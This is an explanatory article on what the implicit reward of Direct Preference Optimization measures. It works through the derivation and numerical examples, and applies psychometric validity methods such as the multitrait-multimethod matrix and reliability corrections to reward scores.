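# What the Implicit Reward Learned by Direct Preference Methods Measures

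## How preference training produces an implicit reward

Developers usually finish training a large language model by having it learn from comparisons. People, or another model, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the most popular methods for this stage, known as DPO. DPO uses the labelled pairs to adjust the model's probabilities directly, without a separate model to grade responses.

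A model trained with DPO can also grade responses. A response's implicit reward is the logarithm of the probability the trained model gives it divided by the probability the model gave it before DPO, multiplied by a constant. Researchers use this score to rank answers, label data and monitor training, usually assuming that a higher score means a response people would like more. But the score is calculated entirely from two probabilities, and it could instead reflect how likely the model is to produce the response, how far training has moved the model, or some feature of the text that has little to do with quality.

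### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, one of those used in the 2023 experiments, holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two machine-written responses and a label for the one a person preferred. The label gives only the order of the two responses. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that most datasets either use a single rater or publish only the aggregated verdict. A pair on which nearly everyone would agree therefore looks the same as one that divides raters evenly.

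Getting from orderings to quantities takes a model of how people choose. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It supposes that every response has an unobserved reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$ for short:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

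Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

An explicit reward model estimates $r$ with a neural network. Developers typically take a language model already trained to follow instructions and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs, which maximises the probability of the observed choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

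In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this reward model becomes the grader for a second round of training. The policy, meaning the language model under training, writes responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards high-scoring text. With no brake, the policy would drift into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. The objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the policy's own starting point:

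$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$. The procedure takes a lot of compute because it involves training several models and sampling from the policy throughout.

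### Solving for the reward

DPO rests on the fact that this objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's responses, of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

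The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, since its values need not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_{y} e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, makes it one. Call that distribution $\pi^*$. What remains to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

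$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Raising a response's reward by $\beta$ multiplies its odds against any other response by about 2.7, so when $\beta$ is small, small differences in reward shift a lot of probability.

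The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and far too costly to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome last term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except that difference. Put the current policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and leave out the term that cancels, and what remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. With $\hat r$ in place of $r$, the loss for training a reward model becomes a loss for training the policy:

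$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. The difference in the bracket is the margin.

The implicit reward leaves out $\beta \log Z(x)$, which *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes as an offset specific to the prompt. The derivation therefore justifies comparing two responses to the same prompt, but not responses to different prompts. Margins are unaffected because the offset cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the policy that is optimal for it, whereas the implicit reward is whatever reward would make the current policy optimal. Such a reward exists even for a badly trained policy, so its existence is not evidence that it matches what people prefer. Even the equivalence of DPO and RLHF depends on an implicit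 assumption that can fail, according to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026).

### One pair, worked through

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the 2023 paper, and take the following invented log-probabilities for a pair partway through training.

| Response | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −42 | −48 | +6 | +0.6 |
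| Rejected | −38 | −34 | −4 | −0.4 |

The margin in implicit reward is 1.0, which corresponds to a $\sigma(1.0)$, or 73%, chance that a person would choose the preferred response. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were the same, so every implicit reward was zero and the loss on every pair was $\log 2$, or 0.69.

The gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. For this pair the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. Pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weighting, the model could degenerate into repeating one word. Even with the weighting, the preferred response can become less probable. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling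 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that several studies have seen the implicit rewards of both responses fall during training. Since the reference model is fixed, this means both responses became less probable. The loss can still go down as long as the rejected response's reward falls further.

The rejected response is still more probable than the chosen one, by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. Under the reference model the factor was $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. The margin is positive because training reduced this factor, even though the rejected response remains more probable. *LSC-DPO* (2026) accordingly describes the margin as how much more the policy favours the chosen response than the reference model does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a preference loss without the reference term could reward responses that were already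 likely before training, whereas the aim is to learn how the policy should depart from its starting point.

The same pair therefore counts as correct under reward accuracy, which is the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward (here the implicit reward). It counts as incorrect under likelihood ranking accuracy, which is the share in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Chen and colleagues call the second measure "ranking accuracy" and consider it more important in practice because users receive text sampled from the policy, not from the ratio of two models.

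Length also affects the comparison. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. If the preferred response above has 60 tokens and the rejected one 40, their averages per token are −0.70 and −0.95, so the preferred response has the higher average despite its lower total. Chen and colleagues report results for both totals and averages, but caution that there is no clear way to sample text according to the average.

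### "Secretly a reward model"

The subtitle of the 2023 paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues support this claim by proving that the log-ratio form can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The paper's main experiments evaluate the policy's outputs. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, GPT-4 as judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Such results are good evidence that the training works, but they don't show how well the implicit reward would grade responses that the model neither wrote nor trained on.

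Related methods follow DPO's general plan but change the loss or the score. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that when every label on a pair agrees, only an infinite reward gap fits the Bradley–Terry model, and DPO's optimum then gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. Their alternative, IPO, keeps the log-ratios but uses a squared loss that moves the gap between them toward a fixed target of $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets the regularization strength, as $\beta$ does in DPO. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5. The gap in the worked pair is already 10, so IPO would narrow it, while DPO would keep widening it. SLiC, as Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) define it in *SLiC-HF*, leaves the reference model out of the score. Its hinge loss falls to zero once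 the preferred response's log-probability leads by a set amount, and a second term keeps the policy near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, also use the name SLiC for a hinge loss on DPO's log-ratio margin. With a required lead of 1 in each case, the worked pair has a loss of 5 under the original version and 0 under the later one. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) replaces the score with $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a margin $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues wanted the training score to match the quantity that guides generation, and they report better results than DPO on chat benchmarks. SimPO's score agrees with per-token likelihood by construction, whereas for DPO and IPO the agreement has to be tested empirically.

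### What depends on the score

Four uses of the implicit reward recur in the literature:

- **Ranking candidates.** A system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes V-STaR, which ranks candidate solutions to maths and coding problems with a verifier trained through DPO. *TreeBoN* (2024) scores unfinished responses during a search, which is possible because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens.
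- **Labelling new pairs.** Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, sample several responses to each prompt from a DPO-trained model, label the highest-scoring one preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected, and run DPO again. They describe the score as "not a perfect proxy for human preferences" and mix human-labelled pairs back into each round.
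- **Selecting data.** *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the size of the margin to decide which existing pairs to train on.
- **Monitoring training.** The code in the original DPO paper returns the implicit rewards along with the loss, so a developer can plot reward accuracy at no extra cost. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues compare that accuracy with the quality of the policy's outputs.

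These uses depend on different properties of the score. Ranking requires only the right order within a prompt, data selection requires the size of the margin to be meaningful, and monitoring requires changes in the score to track changes in what the model writes. Researchers also test the score as a reward model. For example, the benchmark in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) includes DPO-trained models as one of three types of reward model.

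The implicit reward can be compared with three things. The first is generation likelihood, the log-probability the policy gives a response. DPO's score subtracts the reference model's log-probability by design, so a gap between score and likelihood is not in itself a defect, but a wide gap would make a high score weaker evidence that the model is likely to write that response. The second is human judgments on pairs held out of training, which come closest to what users of the score want to know. The baseline for reward accuracy on these pairs is 50%, the result of guessing. The third is the scores of explicit reward models, which allow a finer comparison because they are numbers and not just orderings. Agreement with these scores is harder to interpret, since two scores trained on the same labels can agree because both capture what people prefer or because both reflect the same flaw in the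 data.

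## How psychometrics tests whether a score measures what it claims

Psychologists who write a test for anxiety or intelligence also have no true values to check its scores against, because nobody can observe either one directly. In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, researchers judge a test by how its scores agree and disagree with other measures.

### Constructs and uses

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call the unobserved quality a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate and assume test performance reflects. For the implicit reward, the construct is how strongly people would prefer a response to a given prompt. This is a quality of a text rather than a person, but the same logic applies. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, extends the principles of validity to scores for objects, such as scores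 for the quality of artistic products.

Cronbach and Meehl warn that the criterion used to check a test may be no more valid than the test itself, and this applies to human labels used to check a score. Their example compares a test of "compulsive rigidity" with the ratings of a psychiatrist who has seen only some of the patient's behaviour, and who may have based a rating partly on how the patient straightened a desk blotter. If four tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all tend to agree, the proper conclusion is that all five reflect some common factor. A new measure can even turn out to be better than the standard that first justified it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, then found that thermometers gave more regular results than touch. So when an implicit reward disagrees with a human label, the disagreement alone doesn't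 show which is wrong.

Validity also depends on how someone uses the score. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, *Open Access files*) likewise defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Some theorists object that this definition confuses what a score means with how people use it, while Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends it for joining the two. Ranking answers, selecting training data and monitoring training are separate uses of the implicit reward, so each needs its own evidence.

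Messick names two ways a score can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the score misses part of the construct, as an implicit reward would if it tracked politeness and ignored factual errors. Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside the construct affects the score, as when a reward rises with length whether or not people like the longer answer. Messick admits that deciding what is irrelevant can be contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability to use mathematics. Similarly, if people prefer fuller answers, some of the effect of length belongs in a measure of preference, though not in a measure of correctness.

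### Kinds of evidence

**Reliability** is how closely repeated scores agree when the thing measured has not changed. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes it as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by "maximally similar methods", and validity as agreement between attempts by maximally different methods. Many comparisons fall between the two.

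Scoring a response twice with the same two models doesn't test the reliability of the implicit reward, because the calculation returns the same number. A more useful test is to repeat the training with a new random seed, or with a new sample of pairs from the same source, and compare the scores for individual responses. Comparing only the accuracy of the two runs can miss differences between them. Du and Nguyen (2023) point out in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* that two models can each reach 50% accuracy but disagree on every item, if they are right on opposite halves of a test.

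**Convergent validity** is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Du and Nguyen looked for it among three measures of instability, which is how much a model's internal representations change from one training run to another. For BERT, the measures correlated above 0.77. Du and Nguyen note that, because nobody had validated any of the three beforehand, a low correlation could have meant either that one measure was invalid or that each captured a different aspect of instability. The same ambiguity arises when an implicit reward and an explicit reward model disagree.

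A score has **discriminant validity** if it is independent of things it is not meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a test that lacks it is a social intelligence test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and tended to correlate more strongly with subtests of general mental alertness. The results did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

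**Predictive validity** is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because it predicts something the employer does care about. For the implicit reward, the outcome is the quality of what the policy writes. A score can predict that quality without measuring preference well. For instance, if longer training raised both reward accuracy and output quality, the two would be correlated even if neither depended on the other.

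### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and two tests can correlate because they share either one. In one early study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The high correlation between the two sets of ratings evidently came mostly from the shared method of rating classmates, rather than from a link between courtesy and honesty.

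To separate the two influences, Campbell and Fiske measure at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulate all the correlations. They then look for four things:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
2. Those correlations should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
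4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods measure them.

The first condition concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity. Few measures in the published data that Campbell and Fiske examined met all four.

A matrix for the implicit reward could take helpfulness and correctness as its traits. Each method then has to produce a separate score for each trait:

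| Method | Helpfulness score | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | Log-ratio from a policy trained with DPO on helpfulness labels | Log-ratio from a policy trained with DPO on correctness labels |
| Likelihood | Log-probability under the helpfulness policy | Log-probability under the correctness policy |
| Explicit reward model | Output of a model trained on helpfulness labels | Output of a model trained on correctness labels |
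| Human judgment | Ratings of how helpful the response is | Ratings of how correct it is |

Adding length in tokens as a nuisance variable gives nine measures and 36 correlations. Implicit rewards aren't comparable across prompts, so each correlation should use either responses to the same prompt or margins between pairs of such responses.

An extract with invented numbers shows how to read the result. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

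| | Implicit reward, helpfulness | Implicit reward, correctness | Human, helpfulness | Human, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, helpfulness | (0.70) | | | |
| Implicit reward, correctness | 0.55 | (0.70) | | |
| Human, helpfulness | **0.40** | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Human, correctness | 0.22 | **0.35** | 0.45 | (0.80) |
| Length | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The bold figures compare the implicit reward with human judgment of the same trait. Both are well above zero and exceed the 0.22 and 0.25 for mismatched traits, so the implicit reward measures something specific to each trait. But the two implicit rewards correlate more strongly with each other, at 0.55, than either does with the matching human ratings, so part of the score comes from the method. Length is a likely contributor, since it correlates at 0.45 with the helpfulness reward and only 0.20 with human ratings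 of helpfulness. Checking the pattern of relationships among traits would take a third trait, such as harmlessness, because two traits have only one relationship between them.

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl use it to set rough bounds on validity. They imagine a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and at 0.60 with performance on a creative laboratory task. If creativity by definition excludes knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. The correlation with the laboratory task tentatively implies that at least 36% is relevant, so the relevant share is between 36% and 84%. In the invented matrix, length and the helpfulness reward share about 20% of their variance. How much of that is irrelevant depends on how much people want longer answers.

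Full matrices were rare in 1959. Campbell and Fiske mostly found fragments, such as one trait measured by two methods, and warned that an isolated correlation can be deceptive. Reward accuracy on a general preference dataset is also a fragment, because it compares two methods on a single trait, "preferred". So it can't distinguish a reward that tracks quality from one that tracks some other feature the labels also favour.

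### Correcting for noise

A modest correlation can mean that two measures capture different things, or that they capture the same thing noisily. Campbell and Fiske accordingly say that any validity figure must be read in the light of the reliabilities of both measures. The standard correction goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. It treats each observed score as a true score plus random error. Random errors have no correlation with each other or with the true scores, so they leave the covariance of the two measures unchanged while increasing the variance of each. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that comes from its true score. It follows that

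$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}$$

If the implicit reward and human ratings of helpfulness correlate at 0.40 and have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation corrected for unreliability is $0.40/\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.8}$, or about 0.53. With these reliabilities, even two measures of the same thing would correlate at only about 0.75.

The correction doesn't account for every cause of a low correlation. Campbell and Fiske also warn that correlations shrink when a sample covers only a narrow range of the trait. If one capable model wrote all the responses, most of them might be about equally good, and the implicit reward would look less valid than it would on a more varied set.

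Reward accuracy needs a different correction because labels are either right or wrong. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels have been flipped at random, and a score picks the truly preferred response with probability $a$. The score matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$$

If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, a score that is always right agrees with 70% of them. A score that is right 85% of the time agrees with $0.85 \times 0.7 + 0.15 \times 0.3$, or 64%, and guessing still agrees with 50%. The noise narrows the range between guessing and a perfect score from 50 percentage points to 20, so a 6-point gap between two scores on this test corresponds to a 15-point gap in their true accuracy.

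Annotators disagree in real preference datasets, but their errors need not be random. If all the wrong labels in the example favour the longer response, a score with the same bias could exceed the 70% accuracy of a perfect score by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. Accuracy above the ceiling for random noise suggests that either the noise estimate is too high or the score reproduces a pattern in the errors.

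### Agreement that comes from the construction of the scores

Another problem is that two of the comparisons for the implicit reward would show some agreement even if the score had nothing to do with preference.

One is the comparison with generation likelihood. The policy's log-probability is also one of the two terms in the implicit reward, so it appears on both sides of the comparison. Write the policy's log-probability as $R + D$, where $R$ is the reference model's log-probability and $D$ is the change that training made. The implicit reward is then $\beta D$. Suppose that $R$ has a standard deviation of 20 across responses, and that $D$ has a standard deviation of 5 and is unrelated to $R$. The correlation between the implicit reward and the policy's log-probability is

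$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{20^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.24$$

The result would be the same if $D$ were random noise. If the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be 0.71. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline. A researcher can estimate a better one by shuffling the values of $D$ among responses to the same prompt, adding them back to $R$ and recalculating the correlation. The observed correlation can fall below that baseline if training tends to lower the probability of responses that the reference model already favoured.

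Psychologists have found similar artefacts. Cronbach and Meehl describe tests that scored "empathy" by how well a judge predicted another person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on the judge's general way of perceiving people, so they were not evidence of skill in reading any particular person. Campbell and Fiske discuss a personality inventory that counted the same item towards several scales, which carried the item's random error into each of them. Their remedy was to use each item only once. The policy's log-probability can't be removed from the implicit reward, but a researcher can compare the reward with the log-probability from a second policy, trained separately on different pairs, so that the random part of $D$ no longer enters both measures.

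The comparison with explicit reward models raises a different problem, because the two kinds of score often come from models trained on the same labels. Suppose that people's preferences account for 40% of the variance in each score, quirks of the shared labels for another 30%, and noise from the individual training run for the rest. The two scores will correlate at 0.70, but they would correlate at only 0.40 if the models had learned from labels with unrelated quirks. Retraining on the same labels reproduces the quirks, so each score appears to have a reliability of 0.70. Spearman's correction then raises the correlation to 1.0, which suggests perfect agreement even though preferences account for only 40% of the variance in each score.

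Campbell and Fiske described a human case of this in ratings of 124 clinical psychology students. Staff and teammates' ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.71, while teammates' ratings and the students' self-ratings correlated at 0.46. The staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own, which may explain the closer agreement. It could also be because staff and teammates both judged the students from the outside, and both sets of ratings combined three judges. Campbell and Fiske gave most weight to the comparison between teammates' ratings and self-ratings, which were independent.

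In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several language models whether summaries were attributable to their source articles. Two reasoning models agreed 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. Yet the models matched the human labels on only about 70% to 74% of summaries. If two models were each right 72% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 60% of summaries. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features of the text. High agreement between automatic scores is therefore weak evidence of validity unless the scores have different sources of error. For reward models, the most direct safeguard is to train two of them on labels from different groups of people and test both against a third group's judgments.

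### Measuring the effect of the instrument

Hung (2026) applied this kind of analysis to AI systems in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. The study examined what language models themselves appear to prefer, not implicit rewards. This is a question in AI welfare research, where studies using different methods had reached conflicting results.

Hung used five prompt formats as instruments to present 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, to eight models. One format asked for a choice between two outcomes, and another asked the model to predict its own choice. Two offered points with a rising penalty, stated in numbers or in words, to measure when the model stopped taking them. The last asked for an exchange rate between outcomes. Repeating everything five times produced 11,400 responses for scoring. Three models gave too few usable answers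 for a balanced analysis, so the main results cover the other five.

Hung used generalisability theory, a method for dividing the variation in scores among its sources. He compared the part of a model's ranking of outcomes that stayed the same across instruments with the part that changed with the instrument. The changing part made up 87.6% of the two combined, but together they accounted for only about a fifth of the total variation. The rest came from random variation between repeats and from patterns that the models had in common.

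Noise alone can make instruments seem to disagree, so Hung also checked what result the method would give if the choice of instrument made no difference. Hung generated 200 synthetic datasets of the same size, in which a single set of preferences for each model produced the scores on all five instruments. Apparent instrument dependence in these datasets averaged 27.8%, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%. The real result was far above what noise would explain, and it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed single instruments, single models or a group of four questionable outcomes.

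Instruments of similar design agreed closely. Direct choices and predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and the two rising-cost formats at 0.86. But direct choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical rising-cost format and at −0.29 with the verbal one, although Hung could not entirely rule out that a wording error caused the negative figure. The reliability of a model's ranking across instruments was 0.35. Hung estimates that doubling the number of times each question is repeated would raise it only to 0.38, while doubling the number of instruments would raise it to 0.52.

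The design can be applied to the implicit reward, but the 87.6% figure can't, because the implicit reward is a ratio of probabilities, not an answer to a prompt. Several implicit rewards, explicit reward models and human raters could score the same responses, and synthetic data could show how much disagreement noise would produce. Hung's results also suggest including different kinds of methods, since several scores built from log-probabilities might agree with one another but not with other measures.

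Researchers often treat a model's score on a mathematics benchmark as its mathematical ability. One way to separate the two is factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain results on many tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis that appeared online in 2026, Kearns (2025) found that the main "ability" this method identified was largely a stand-in for model size. Another approach, which predicts performance from scaling trends, had the same problem and also ignored measurement error.

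In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences abilities, and abilities influence benchmark results, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model removed the dominant size factor and predicted performance on unseen benchmarks better than the scaling approach did. Response length could affect the implicit reward in a similar way. If all the scores in a comparison rise with length, their common factor may be mostly length, and a researcher who leaves length out of the analysis could mistake that factor for preference.

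## What the theory says the implicit reward should measure

If DPO worked exactly as its derivation describes, the implicit reward of a response would equal the reward behind people's choices minus a number that depends only on the prompt. That claim rests on a theorem about which rewards a ratio of probabilities can express. The theorem assumes that a single reward explains people's choices and that the policy is flexible enough to represent it, and either assumption can fail.

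### The equivalence theorem

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends on the prompt alone:

$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

No amount of preference data can distinguish between equivalent rewards. They also lead to the same optimal policy in RLHF, so it doesn't matter for training which one the data came from.

By the theorem, every such class of rewards contains a member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$, the prompt-only term from DPO's derivation, from any reward in the class leaves this member, where $\pi$ is the policy that is optimal under that reward. No other member has this form, because adding a nonzero constant to all the rewards for a prompt would multiply all the policy's probabilities by the same factor, and they would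 no longer sum to 1.

DPO therefore loses nothing by writing the reward as a log-ratio. It just fixes the zero point for each prompt.

### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r}$ gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to $Z = 2.15$. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives the optimal policy.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Optimal policy | Implicit reward |
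|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

Each implicit reward is the true reward minus $\log 2.15 \approx 0.77$, so the differences between responses and their ranking are exactly right. But B is the most probable response, even though people would choose C over B 73% of the time. The reference model made C a third as likely as B, and C's reward advantage of 1 multiplies its odds relative to B by only 2.7.

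The policy in the table scores higher than one that always answers C once the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward. Always answering C would earn the full reward of 2, but the KL penalty would be $\log 10$, or 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The policy in the table earns 1.06 on average and has a KL penalty of 0.30, for a total of 0.77.

The policy's own log-probability differs from the implicit reward. At the optimum, it equals the reference model's log-probability plus the reward divided by $\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt. Ranking responses by log-probability therefore penalizes those that are unlikely under the reference model, while ranking by implicit reward does not. The two rankings can differ even with perfect training, as they do here for B and C.

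### Comparing scores across prompts

A second prompt with the same reference probabilities but true rewards of 10, 11 and 12 has the same implicit rewards of −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. The worst response to this prompt has a lower implicit reward than response C to the original prompt (−0.77 versus 1.23), even though its true reward is higher (10 versus 2).

The zero point also depends on how good the reference model already was. If the reference probabilities in the table were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so that the reference model usually gave the best answer, C would score only 0.32, though its true reward would still be 2. The implicit reward is therefore closer to a measure of how much better a response is than what the reference model would normally write. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the implicit reward's average over the reference model's own responses is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}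 \,\|\, \pi)$. This average is −0.27 with the table's original probabilities. It is negative whenever training has changed the policy, which helps explain why likelihoods often fall during training.

This doesn't matter when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt, but it does when they filter a dataset by keeping every answer that scores above some threshold, because the threshold would favour prompts on which the reference model did badly.

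Explicit reward models don't fully avoid the problem, because their training loss also uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Their zero point for each prompt depends on the network and how it generalises. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) studies asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. It argues that this should reduce annotation mistakes, because such pairs tend to differ more in reward. These comparisons could also supply the missing information by giving an explicit reward model a common zero point across prompts. DPO's loss could not use them unchanged, because the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms would no longer cancel.

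### The units of the score

Differences in the implicit reward are in log-odds of choice, and $\beta$ converts the policy's log-ratios into those units. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 in the example changes the optimal policy to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, so C becomes the most probable response. The implicit rewards become −1.06, −0.06 and 0.94. Consecutive rewards are still 1 apart because the gaps between log-ratios have doubled while $\beta$ has halved. In theory, $\beta$ affects how far the policy has to move to produce a given margin, but not the size of the margin. Raw log-ratios from models trained with different values of $\beta$ are therefore comparable only after each is multiplied by its own model's $\beta$.

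Log-odds combine how much better one response is with how consistently people notice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* makes this explicit by letting the amount of noise in people's judgments vary by prompt. The probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

where $q(x)$ is the noise for that prompt. Choices reveal only the ratio. A reward gap of 2 with a noise level of 2 gives the same 73% as a gap of 1 with a noise level of 1. So although the zero point cancels from a margin, margins from different prompts still may not be comparable as amounts of quality. A margin of 1 on a vague request for advice could reflect a bigger difference in quality than a margin of 1 on an arithmetic question. This matters for selecting training pairs by the size of the margin, and hardly at all for ranking answers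 to one prompt.

### When no single reward explains the choices

The theorem covers only preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, which *From Approximation to Emergence* describes as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test of whether a set of choice probabilities fits. A reward exists only if the log-odds of those probabilities sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

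For instance, if people favour A over B with log-odds of 1, and B over C with log-odds of 1, they have to favour A over C with log-odds of 2, an 88% majority. If they favour C over A instead, no set of scores can match all three results. Training will still return scores, but they are a compromise and can rank responses differently from how people would on reflection.

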